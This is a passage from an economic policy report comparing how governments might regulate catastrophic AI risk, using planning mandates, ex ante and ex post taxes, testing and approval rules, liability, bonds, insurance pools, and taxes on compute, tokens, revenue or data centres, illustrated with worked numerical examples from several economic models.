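A governance mandate usually fixes neither a price nor a quantity, so the closest theory is that of Coglianese and Lazer (2003). Their *Management-Based Regulation* divides a company's activity into planning, acting and output. A regulator can require the company to plan how it will control a risk, control how it acts by prescribing a technology, or limit the results. Taxes and tradeable permits usually belong with limits on results, because someone has to measure the results to work out what each company owes.

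Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on how much it costs government to measure results and on how much companies differ from one another or change over time.

| | Companies are alike and stable | Companies differ or keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Prescribe a technology or regulate results | Regulate results, including by a charge |
| Results are costly to measure | Prescribe a technology | Require companies to plan |

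Food safety shows how a planning rule works. American inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse their own processes. Each plant must find the points where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each and decide what to do if it exceeds that limit. Inspectors can review the plan and records and take their own samples.

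Catastrophic risk from AI seems to meet both conditions for a planning rule. Officials cannot directly observe how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and although frontier developers may resemble one another at any one time, their methods keep changing. By contrast, a meter can cheaply measure data centres' electricity use, so a government that wants less of it can charge for it directly.

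A planning rule still needs a clear purpose. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the government knows in general what it wants to achieve, even if it cannot measure progress well. Otherwise the government has no basis for judging whether a plan is good.

The government also has to decide whether to require only a plan or to make the company carry it out. Requiring a plan is enough when a company would benefit from what it found but does not expect enough benefit to justify looking. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow the plan.

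If following the plan would cost the company more than it gained, the law must also require the company to follow it. In the opening example, a plan that included the two months of testing would leave the developer $35 million worse off. In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, the developer would follow such a plan only if it expected a penalty of more than $35 million for ignoring it. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the fine alone would not be enough, though the developer might also lose customers if the breach became public.

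If the law enforces only the plans that companies choose to write, some may stop planning to avoid being forced to take expensive measures. A company that discovers a costly way to protect the public also has a reason to hide it from the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer therefore argue that a duty to carry out plans needs at least some rules that make the planning transparent. Publication and outside audits could make AI developers' planning transparent, provided that the published plan includes what the company found.

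In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese, who helped develop this theory, and Nash write that strategies such as planning rules can yield positive results, but probably not results significant or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The case for using them in AI also depends partly on how hard the danger is to measure. If evaluators learned to measure a particular danger cheaply and accurately, a limit or a charge might become the better way to control it.

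### Seven criteria

The first five criteria below follow mainly from this theory. The last two concern politics and public money, which the theory largely leaves out. The answers can differ between duties, even for the same developer.

1. Measurement: can anyone measure the harm, or something that rises and falls with it? If so, a government can charge for it, or set a limit if the harm has a threshold. If not, a duty to plan and report has a stronger case.
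2. Knowledge: who knows how to reduce the harm? If the company knows best, a charge or a management-based rule lets it choose the method. If the regulator knows a method that works everywhere, it can simply require it.
3. Agreement: do the company and the public agree on the size of the harm? If managers underestimate it, an audit may correct their estimate, while an ex ante charge can use the public's estimate instead.
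4. Ability to pay: can the company pay for the harm it might cause? If it cannot, an ex post charge will be too weak, and the government needs an ex ante charge or a rule about conduct.
5. Gaming: can the company satisfy the rule without reducing the harm? It might shift its work to something untaxed, write a plan that promises little or hide an expensive finding.
6. Enactment and reach: can a government pass the measure and enforce it across borders? Who sets the terms also matters. Weitzman suggests that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, prices will be more flexible but may be more exposed to special interests.
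7. Revenue: does the measure raise money for oversight? A governance mandate raises none unless the law adds a fee. A corrective charge raises some, but less as companies become safer.

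## Can a charge be set when the danger is disputed?

To set a corrective charge, a government needs an estimate of expected harm, and people who study AI risk disagree widely about it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, a developer would owe $100 million a year if the yearly chance of it were 0.01%, and $10 billion if the chance were 1%.

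Economists have recently built several models of how to regulate a technology whose danger is uncertain. In some, a limit on use does better than a tax, and in others a tax works well. The results depend mostly on whether the company and the government agree about the danger and on how they learn more about it.

### A developer that believes its model is safe

The preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer over two periods. In the first, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited group of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but each extra user adds less to that chance than the one before. In the second, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to sell the product to everyone or withdraw it.

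Each licence the developer sells harms people besides the buyer. For example, social media run by AI might polarise public opinion and so affect people who never use it. The developer may suffer a little of this harm, but it ignores the rest. It also expects less harm than society does. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this difference as honest disagreement, in which neither side changes its mind just because the other disagrees.

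Even without regulation, a developer will sometimes test if it fears enough harm to itself. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks. But a developer that expects little harm to itself will release at once without testing.

This example uses their equations. A licence is worth 10 to its user, and the developer charges 10 for it. Each licence harms all nine users and the developer. Society expects harm of 1.5 per person, or 15 in total, so a licence has a net value of −5 and the developer should not release the product. The developer expects harm of only 0.2 per person.

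| Tax on each licence | Tax the developer expects to pay | Harm it expects to suffer | Its expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | +9.8 |
| Ex post, if the developer shared society's estimate | 13.5 | 1.5 | −5 |
| Ex post, with the developer's own estimate | 1.8 | 0.2 | +8 |
| Ex ante, equal to society's estimate of harm to users | 13.5 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Ex ante, corrected for the developer's optimism | 14.8 | 0.2 | −5 |

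The ex post tax equals the harm that the nine users suffer. If the developer agreed with society about the danger, it would expect to lose 5 on each licence and hold back. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that when beliefs agree, this tax leads the developer to make the right decisions about testing and release. When beliefs differ, the developer expects to gain 8 and goes ahead. If society turns out to be right, the developer will pay 13.5 per licence and regret the release, but the harm will already have happened.

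An ex ante tax uses society's estimate instead, so the developer's optimism no longer lowers the bill. In this example, a tax of 13.5 is enough to stop the release, but it is slightly too low because the developer also underestimates the harm to itself by 1.3. Adding that gives the corrected tax of 14.8, which makes the developer's expected gain equal to society's.

The correction changes the decision only in close cases. For example, if society expected harm of 1.05 per person, a licence would be worth −0.5 to society, but the developer would expect to gain 0.35 after an uncorrected tax of 9.45. To correct the tax, the regulator has to know that the developer's private estimate is 0.2. The developer has a reason to hide that estimate, because claiming to expect 1.5 would cut its tax from 14.8 to 13.5. With millions of users instead of nine, the developer's own share of the harm would probably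 be so small that the correction would hardly affect the decision to release.

### Why the size of a test is harder to tax

Private beliefs cause more trouble when the developer decides how many people to include in a test. To see why, let each of the nine users stand for a large group, so that the developer can test on a fraction of them. Suppose an informative test will show harm of either 0.5 or 2.5 per person, and society thinks the two results equally likely. The developer should release the product if the harm is 0.5, which makes each licence worth 5, and withdraw it if the harm is 2.5. Suppose also that the chance of an informative test is the square root of the share of users who take part, and that both periods count equally.

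| Share of users in the test | Chance of learning the harm | Expected cost of the test to society | Expected later gain to society | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 25% | 2.8 | 5.6 | +2.8 |
| One quarter | 50% | 11.25 | 11.25 | 0 |

Society does best with a test on one sixteenth of users. But a developer that is sure the test will go well expects a later gain twice as large as society expects. Even if it paid the corrected ex ante tax in each period, it would test on a quarter of users, and society would expect to gain nothing from the test. To prevent this, the regulator would also have to correct for the developer's overconfidence in the test, which would again require knowing what the developer privately believes.

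Guerreiro and colleagues therefore ask what a regulator can do without knowing the developer's beliefs. They first look for the best linear tax, meaning a fixed amount per licence in each period. This tax still leads to the right release decision later. Once the test results are in, the regulator sets the tax at zero if release is worthwhile and at the full price of the licence if it isn't. Even a very optimistic developer has no reason to sell a product when it keeps none of the price. In the first period, however, the regulator has to set one rate for developers with different beliefs. More optimistic developers test on more people, so a rate set for the average developer is generally wrong for the others.

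The best policy in the model is mandatory testing followed by an approval rule. The regulator caps the test at one sixteenth of users, then permits or forbids full release based on the results. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so none would choose a test smaller than the cap. All of them therefore test on exactly the right number of people, and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is.

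A tax can copy this rule if its rate can jump. The government would charge nothing to a developer that tested on exactly one sixteenth of users, and would take at least all the revenue of a developer that did anything else. The result is therefore an argument against charging a single rate per licence, not against every possible tax. A tax whose rate jumps this way is close to a prohibition, as are Kaplow and Shavell's steepest schedules.

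### What the approval rule depends on

The case for approval depends on judging the outcome by society's estimate of the harm. If the developer is right that the harm is 0.2 per person, a licence is worth 8 to everyone combined, and a regulator that blocks it loses that value. The ex post tax would have charged 1.8 and let the release go ahead. An advantage of charging for actual harm is that the government does not have to predict the harm correctly.

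Guerreiro and colleagues accept that ex post taxes work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree, and the government can make developers pay for damage. They think American reliance on liability suits those conditions, while Europe's bans and supervised testing suit greater disagreement. They also discuss a related model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which unrestricted ex ante taxes achieve the best outcome. Unlike Gans's model, theirs assumes that developers have private and conflicting beliefs.

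The regulator in their model also sees the test results and acts on them in the public interest. The three economists acknowledge that, in practice, large companies may influence the regulator and the cost of compliance may discourage innovation. The test must also reveal the danger. A limited release may show how often a chatbot gives bad advice, but officials may learn little from it about an attack that only a few skilled people would attempt.

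Experience with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision, provides little evidence either way. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds that sandboxes appear to benefit the companies that take part, but that the available evidence does not show whether they are good policy. Sandboxes also usually relax rules for participants, whereas the test in Guerreiro and colleagues' model restricts a company that would rather release to everyone.

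Users may also misjudge harm to themselves, which makes the developer's incentives worse. Suppose a licence gives its user 12 of immediate benefit but does 2 of harm by weakening memory or skills. A user who ignored that harm would pay 12 instead of 10. The developer's expected gain under the ex post tax would rise from 8 to 10, while the licence would still be worth −5 to society. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the approval rule still works if the regulator counts the harm to users.

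### Would a board duty have the same flaw?

Neither the mandatory test nor the approval rule is a board duty. Guerreiro and colleagues do not model one, but their example can be used to work out what a board might do. If the law required directors to weigh harm to everyone, not just to the company, directors who accepted the developer's estimate would subtract 2 from 10, value each licence at 8, and approve the release. They could do so even after reading every report and debating the risk in good faith. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, shareholders could not win a suit over an honest mistake about the odds.

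A duty that directors carry out using the company's own optimistic beliefs therefore has the same flaw as the ex post tax. It is weaker in one respect, because the tax takes money from the developer if the harm is large.

A governance mandate can reduce the problem by bringing in an outside estimate. An auditor might reject the figure of 0.2, or the law might require a limited test and publication of the results. But as in the report's opening example, better information would not be enough. A developer convinced that the harm was 2.5 per person would still gain from the release, because it would earn 10 per licence and itself suffer only 2.5 of the harm. Someone would also need the power to stop the release.

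### A limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo drop Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption that everyone sees the test results. In their model, a company learns privately as it develops a technology, and the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how quickly. Development is irreversible because people who have learned to build something dangerous cannot unlearn it. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that gives the best result in the worst case, across all the ways the company might learn.

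In the November 2025 version of the paper, that policy is a hard limit on development, with no tax on extra development below it. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as it gathers its own evidence. The limit might apply to the computing power used to train a model or to the number of people who can use a product.

When there is no tax below the limit, a company's decision to stop is a useful signal. The company is keener than society to continue, so if even the company wants to stop, society would want it to stop too. A tax that jumped at a certain level of development could make this signal unreliable, because the company might stop just short of that level to save money, even though it had learned nothing bad and society would benefit if it continued.

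The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next stage of development is worth 10 to both the company and society if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the company loses 20 and society loses 100. The company will continue if it is more than 67% sure that the technology is safe, but society would want it to be more than 91% sure. If the company's confidence rises from 70% to 80% over several stages because nothing has gone wrong, it will continue at each stage, even though society, with the same information, would have stopped it.

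Weak optimism is plausible when harm is rare and extreme, because the absence of a disaster makes a dangerous technology look safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this point against the argument by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that gradual release and learning from experience are the best way to make AI safe. They reply that a little learning can be worse than none if it encourages a company to take risks that society would refuse. If policy sets no hard limit, as with a constant tax on each unit of development, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

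The limit also stops a company that has strong private evidence of safety, because the regulator can't distinguish it from one that is only weakly optimistic. A regulator with little expertise will be slow to adjust the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo defend planning for the worst case when a new technology is risky, though they do not think it is always, or even often, a good guide to policy.

A charge can still raise revenue in this framework. In the 2024 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the limit with a fixed fee that the company pays before it starts. Because the fee does not rise with development, it does not affect the company's later decision to continue or stop. But the company will not start if the fee is higher than the gain it expects.

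### When a tax is enough

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a result more favourable to taxes. They model an economy in which many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. For instance, schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

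In this model, everyone shares the same estimate of the risk, and the estimate falls as time passes without a disaster. Society therefore does best by adopting the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Waiting reduces the number of sectors that would be stuck with the technology if a disaster happened.

Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can justify slower adoption. In one example, a sector produces 1.2 a year with the new technology and 1 with the old. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and society discounts future income at 5%. The chance that disaster strikes this year and the sector cannot switch back is 0.25%. The damage would then exceed the sector's output by 0.6 a year at first, and would grow as the technology improves.

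| | New technology improves 3% a year | New technology improves 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from using it this year | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total loss if the sector is stuck after a disaster | 63 | 93 |
| Expected loss from using it this year | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Best choice | Switch | Wait |

Companies adopt a technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax that differs by sector can fully correct this, but a single policy for all sectors generally cannot, because the sectors where the technology could do the most harm to society are not always the ones where companies would lose the most. AI that spreads disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a government that can't set separate taxes can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors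 until the risk is low enough.

The tax works here because companies and the government agree about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that evidence arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people mostly learn from use, they learn much less during a delay. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model by Gans in which learning from use can justify faster adoption, as long as companies can reverse it.

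| Model | How people learn about the danger | Best policy | What a charge can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited release, with public results | Mandatory testing, then approval | A linear tax gets later release right, but not the size of the test |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Development, with results the company may keep private | A hard limit that moves with the regulator's evidence | A fixed fee can raise money |
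| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passing without a disaster | Gradual adoption, safest sectors first | Taxes that differ by sector reach the best outcome |

These results are theoretical, so their relevance depends on how well their assumptions fit the case. For catastrophic risks from a new frontier model, private knowledge and disagreement seem hard to ignore, which favours testing and limits. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions may fit better when an existing technology spreads into schools, media or other sectors and officials can see the damage it does in each.

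### When the harm is larger than the company

A charge can fail even when everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and there is a 1% chance each year that its model does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer can lose no more than $50 billion, so under liability or an ex post charge it expects to pay only $0.5 billion a year and is judgment-proof for the other 95% of the harm.

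Like the developer with only $2 billion in the earlier example, it would refuse some precautions that are worth their cost to society. A precaution that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save it nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

Guerreiro and colleagues study this problem by assuming that a developer's tax cannot exceed its sales revenue. Ex post taxes then fail at both the testing and release stages, even if the developer and society hold the same beliefs. Ex ante taxes still lead to the right release decision, but the tests are too large. In the earlier example, a tax equal to the expected harm to users would be 13.5 per licence, but the developer can pay only 10. If it shared society's estimate, it would expect to suffer harm of 1.5 for each person in the test, while society's loss would be 5. It would therefore test on about 69% of users instead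 of 6%. The limited test and approval rule still work, because they do not depend on the developer's ability to pay.

For the developer with $50 billion in assets, an ex ante charge would be $10 billion a year. The company would bear the full expected harm while it could still pay. If the product did not earn enough to cover the charge, the developer would have to withdraw it or, if safer products were charged less, make it safer. But to set this charge, the government would have to choose one of the disputed probabilities.

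Koh and Sanguanmoo add another objection to ex post charges. The government can charge for the true danger only if someone develops the technology far enough to reveal it. If the technology is very dangerous, the purpose of regulation is to prevent that much development.

### Bonds, insurance and the nuclear pool

Governments can require a company to post a bond in advance, which is money or a financial guarantee that the company loses if harm occurs and gets back otherwise. This prevents the owners from taking the money out of the company before victims can claim it, but it does not enable a small company to pay for a large disaster. If the developer above posted its entire $50 billion, it would still expect to lose only $0.5 billion a year. A bond for the full $1 trillion would be impractical because, even at a financing cost of 5%, it would cost $50 billion a year, five times the expected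 harm.

A smaller bond may be more useful if the developer forfeits it for breaking a rule. For example, the government could keep $5 billion if the developer released a model without a required test. The bond would then help enforce a rule about conduct instead of putting a price on harm, so officials would not need to wait for a disaster or measure its damage.

Compulsory insurance brings in money from outside the company. If an insurer agreed that there was a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage and had enough capital to pay, it would charge at least $10 billion a year. The developer's premium would then depend on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of its own, and the developer could lower it by becoming safer. Guerreiro and colleagues include mandatory insurance among the measures that work better than ex post charges when a company's liability is limited.

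But the insurer can also run out of money. One with $100 billion to lose would expect to pay only $1 billion a year for this risk, and might set its premium accordingly. Insurers may also refuse to sell. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. If the law required full cover and nobody offered it, the law would act as a ban. If it required less, the developer would again have little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

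The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957, through the Price-Anderson Act. Each large commercial reactor must carry all the private insurance available, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the contributions from roughly 95 reactors provide about $16 billion. The act limits the industry's liability to this amount, and Congress has promised to consider further action if an accident costs more.

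Supporters value the pool because it gives victims access to far more money than one operator's insurance would. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy, because operators do not have to pay for damage beyond it. The pool does more to compensate victims than to deter accidents, because the owner of the reactor that failed contributes no more per reactor to the second layer than the other owners do. The other owners still have a reason to watch for carelessness, since they would share the cost.

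An AI pool would have far fewer members. Six developers contributing $166 million each would raise about $1 billion. If each had $50 billion and contributed all of it, they would raise $300 billion, still less than a third of the damage in the example. The pool might be worth even less after a disaster, because investors could lose confidence in all six companies at once.

### Harm that money cannot repair

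Bonds, insurance and pools can compensate people only if there are survivors, institutions able to pay them, and losses that money can make up for. If an AI catastrophe killed most of humanity or permanently deprived people of control over their future, even a fully funded $1 trillion reserve could not compensate for the loss. Neither could an ex ante charge, however the government used the revenue.

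These instruments can therefore help only by making the disaster less likely. The threat of losing a bond or paying a claim may make a developer more careful, but that threat is limited to what the developer or its insurer can lose. An ex ante charge does not have that limit, as long as the developer can pay it each year, but it depends on a disputed estimate of the danger.

An approval rule avoids the problem of payment but still requires an estimate of the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues consider the case in which nobody can reverse a release. A test then can't inform any later decision, and the best policy is to permit a release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. The regulator has to make that decision once, using the same uncertain probability it would have needed to set the charge.

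## Does taxing compute or revenue tax the danger?

Even if a government settled on a probability of catastrophe, it could not measure the danger directly, so it would have to tax something it can count. The main candidates are the compute used to train a model, the tokens the model produces, the developer's revenue, and data centres' receipts or electricity use. A tax on any of these makes AI safer only if the danger rises and falls with the quantity taxed.

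### Four bases compared

Of the four, training compute tracks severe risk most closely, because more compute has generally produced more capable models. It is also fairly easy to observe. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to research cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). But compute measures the size of a training run, not how careful the developer is. A tax on training alone would also encourage developers to train smaller models and let them work longer on each question.

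A token tax falls on the use of AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage of the price of AI services sold to final consumers, with sales between businesses exempt. At a 10% rate, a developer would pay 10 cents on each dollar it billed for tokens. Tokens are hard to count because the same sentence can produce different counts in different languages or models, and some models generate hidden tokens while they reason. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check developers' counts. The fallback would be an average rate for each type of model, and the last resort would be inspecting the system itself. They acknowledge that neither the cloud companies' checks nor the average rates work reliably yet. Companies that run open models on their own hardware could avoid the tax altogether.

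The number of tokens sold may be a reasonable guide to harms that grow with use, such as bad legal advice, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because an attacker may need only a few answers. A developer that kept its most dangerous model for internal use would sell no tokens from it. Gan reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

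Revenue is the easiest base to audit, since companies already keep accounts, but it is also an imperfect measure of danger. A developer can train a dangerous model before it has any revenue to tax. A company that also sells advertising or phones would be taxed mostly on those sales, unless the law separated its AI revenue from the rest.

A tax on data centres would target the danger even less precisely. Utilities already meter the centres' electricity, but Faivre and Cen note that working out how much of it is used for AI is much harder. For example, a search engine's electricity might count if people's searches later become training data. Industry officials say cloud computing is still the main use of American data centres, according to WPXI's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. A charge on data centres' receipts or electricity would therefore fall largely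 on customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Existing designs for taxing compute have aims other than safety. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, intended to reduce carbon emissions and air pollution. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would pay about $46 million a year, whether it trained a frontier model or stored photographs. In Canada, Alberta plans a 2% levy on the computer hardware of data centres that draw at least 75 megawatts from the grid. Mondaq's *Alberta Confirms New AI Data Centre Levy* explains that companies can subtract the levy from their provincial income tax. A data centre with C$1 billion of hardware would owe C$20 million, but would pay nothing extra once its provincial income tax reached that amount.

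| Base | How officials could measure it | Who may bear the cost | What it discourages | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers' records, cloud companies' logs | Developers' owners, customers, chip suppliers | Large training runs | Differences in care; dangerous models that need little compute |
| Tokens | Bills, checked against cloud logs | Mainly users | Paid use of AI | Internal use; attacks that need few tokens |
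| Company revenue | Accounts | Owners and customers | Sales, especially at low margins | Dangerous models that earn nothing |
| Data-centre receipts or electricity | Accounts or meters | Data-centre owners and all their customers | Computing or power use in general | Differences between frontier AI and other computing |

The third column is uncertain because the company that pays a tax may pass it on. In general, the side of the market that can adjust less bears more of the cost. Suppose a 1% rise in the price of computing time leads suppliers to offer 2% more and buyers to buy 1% less. Buyers will then bear about two thirds of a $10 tax on a block of computing time. But if suppliers have a fixed number of chips and can sell all of them, suppliers will bear the full $10.

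In that second case, the tax raises money without reducing computing. The short run may be close to this case. Anthropic has said that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity, as Gan notes. Over several years, lower profits would lead suppliers to build less, and buyers would bear more of the tax. A tax on training alone could have a faster effect, because chip owners could switch their chips to serving customers.

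### When safety tests are part of the base

A tax on compute can also penalise the developer that takes more care. Suppose two developers each use $1 billion of compute to train a model, and one uses another $200 million of compute for safety tests. A 10% tax on all compute would cost the careful developer $20 million more than the other.

| $ million | Developer that skips the tests | Developer that runs the tests |
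|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute for safety tests | 0 | 200 |
| Tax at 10% of all compute | 100 | 120 |
| Tax with the tests exempt | 100 | 100 |
| Tax with the tests deducted from training compute | 100 | 80 |

Exempting the tests removes the penalty but doesn't reward the developer for running them. The government could reward testing by letting the developer deduct the cost of the tests from its taxable training compute, as in the last row. A tax on revenue, like the exemption, would neither penalise nor reward testing.

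Both the exemption and the deduction require someone to decide what counts as a safety test. This would still be true if the tax covered only training, since some tests involve further training, for example to find out what an attacker could teach the model. Gan points out that telling safety research from capability research is harder than seeing how much compute a company uses, and that genuine safety research can make models more capable. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

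This overlap would give developers a reason to relabel ordinary training as safety work. If the careless developer relabelled $200 million of its training this way, it would save $20 million under the exemption and $40 million under the deduction. To detect this, an auditor would need access to the experiments and enough expertise to judge their purpose. The tax would depend on much the same inspection that a governance mandate requires.

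*AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests a bond that would be refunded with interest as long as the model caused no safety problems within a set period. This would avoid having to judge the purpose of each experiment, but it would be little use against a danger that appeared later.

### As models need less compute

A tax at a fixed rate per FLOP collects less for the same output as developers learn to use compute more efficiently. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the code for a website. If its developer halves the compute needed for an answer, the tax on that answer also halves, even though the answer is just as useful. The tax on a dangerous answer would fall in the same way, even though the answer would be just as dangerous.

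How quickly this happens matters a great deal. The table shows three illustrative rates of improvement, starting with a training run that incurs $100 million in tax.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed for the same capability | Tax after one year | Tax after three years | Increase in the rate needed to restore $100 million after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | $50 million | $12.5 million | 8 times |
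| Two thirds | $33 million | $3.7 million | 27 times |
| Nine tenths | $10 million | $0.1 million | 1,000 times |

Legal compute thresholds have the same problem. If a model needed 10^26 operations to train today and the requirement fell by two thirds each year, a developer could train an equally capable model three years later with about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both California's threshold and Europe's.

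The tax might still raise plenty of money from the leading developers, who could spend the savings on larger training runs. It would weaken most for companies that reach the same dangerous capabilities later. To keep up, the government would have to adjust the rate to what models can do. That would require measuring capability directly, which a tax on compute was supposed to make unnecessary.

A compute tax would also encourage developers to use compute more efficiently. *AI Cap-and-Trade* argues that American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of their training and running costs. Such efficiency should please a government that wants to save electricity, but it may make dangerous capabilities cheaper and harder to detect for a government trying to limit them.

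Irwin and colleagues argue that a tax on tokens is more stable because the number of tokens in the answer stays the same. That is true of a fixed sum per token, but they propose a percentage tax, and the bill would still fall if competition forced developers to pass their savings on to customers.

### Does dearer compute make developers safer?

A tax that ignores safety might still affect it by changing how developers use their compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this in a model where competing developers buy compute at a common price and divide it between performance and safety:

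p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^−θ

Here p is the model's performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance. X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and on safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve as a developer adds compute. Finally, θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

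Each developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody does and every developer suffers a loss. Jensen and colleagues use a computer to find the spending plans that no developer would want to depart from. When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that performance grows faster than safety as developers use more compute.

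Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5 and a tax leads every developer to halve its compute for both purposes. The odds of avoiding disaster then change by a factor of 0.5^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to 10.7 to 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90% to about 91%. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1, and the chance falls to about 88%. These figures show only the direction of the effect, because in the full model developers also change how they divide their compute.

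Safety work falls by half in both cases. When the tax helps, it does so by making models less capable, not by getting developers to spend more on safety. This matters to a government that wants more testing.

Nobody can measure θ from a developer's accounts. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, and suggest that cheaper compute might improve safety in such a case. But harmlessness in chat is only limited evidence about catastrophic risk, and more capable models may be disproportionately hard to control. Their model of the race also treats compute as the only input and doesn't let developers enter or leave. They checked their results for many sets of values but did not prove them.

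Exempting smaller companies from a tax could increase the danger. Irwin and colleagues would tax only AI companies above a revenue threshold, which would make computing relatively cheap for smaller rivals. In Jensen and colleagues' model, helping a less productive developer catch up can be harmful when θ is high, because close competitors skimp on safety, while a developer with a comfortable lead has more room to be careful. In the same model, a large enough subsidy for one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero because nobody else can compete, but few governments would want to create a monopoly for that reason.

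Later models do not settle whether real developers meet the condition on θ. Tsoy compares other instruments and finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety without using public money, but reduce profits and may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but taxpayers fund them.

A tax could also pay for safety research. According to Gan, the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should fund this research. Gan's model of three racing labs suggests that the labs would offset some of the benefit. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs would respond by putting 61% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, so the chance would fall only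 to 66%.

### Could a tax help by slowing development?

Some people would accept a blunt tax because it would slow down all AI developers. They would have to show that the tax would delay dangerous models by a useful amount, and that the extra time would make those models safer.

Gan does not model a tax, but the equations in the racing model give a rough idea of how much a tax might delay a race. In that model, a lab's research speed rises with the square root of the compute it uses for research. Installed compute doubles every six months, so a lab that moves more slowly has more compute when it reaches each later stage. Halving the share of compute that goes to research therefore extends an 18-month race by only about four months.

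If each lab keeps its budget fixed, a 10% tax reduces the compute it can buy by 9%. By Gan's formula, the race would then last about 18.5 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. A delay of a year would reduce that chance to 47%, but would require a tax of about 550%.

Labs might avoid even the shorter delay by taking compute from their customers. In the model, 45% of a lab's compute serves customers, so a lab with 9% less compute in total could leave research and safety untouched by cutting the compute for customers by a fifth. It would lose revenue but not fall behind its competitors.

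The second part of the argument depends on what people learn during the delay. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual level reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Without such learning, delay only lengthens the time people spend exposed to models that are already dangerous. A compute tax could slow that learning, because safety researchers would also pay more for compute.

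*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats this as a choice between learning by developing a technology and learning by waiting, which postpones its benefits. Its recommended policy is also a limit that changes with the evidence, and it leaves open whether AI warrants any action yet. However, Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster progress can reduce total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself dangerous.

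A domestic tax that passed both tests would still achieve less if developers abroad continued the activity it taxed. A domestic limit would have the same problem, but it would avoid the uncertainty Weitzman described about how companies respond to a price.

### The economic case for these taxes

Most advocates of compute and token taxes are concerned with jobs and public money. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for slowing automation (reported in Albrecht, 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). Slowing automation might give workers time to adjust, but it would not necessarily slow the most dangerous research.

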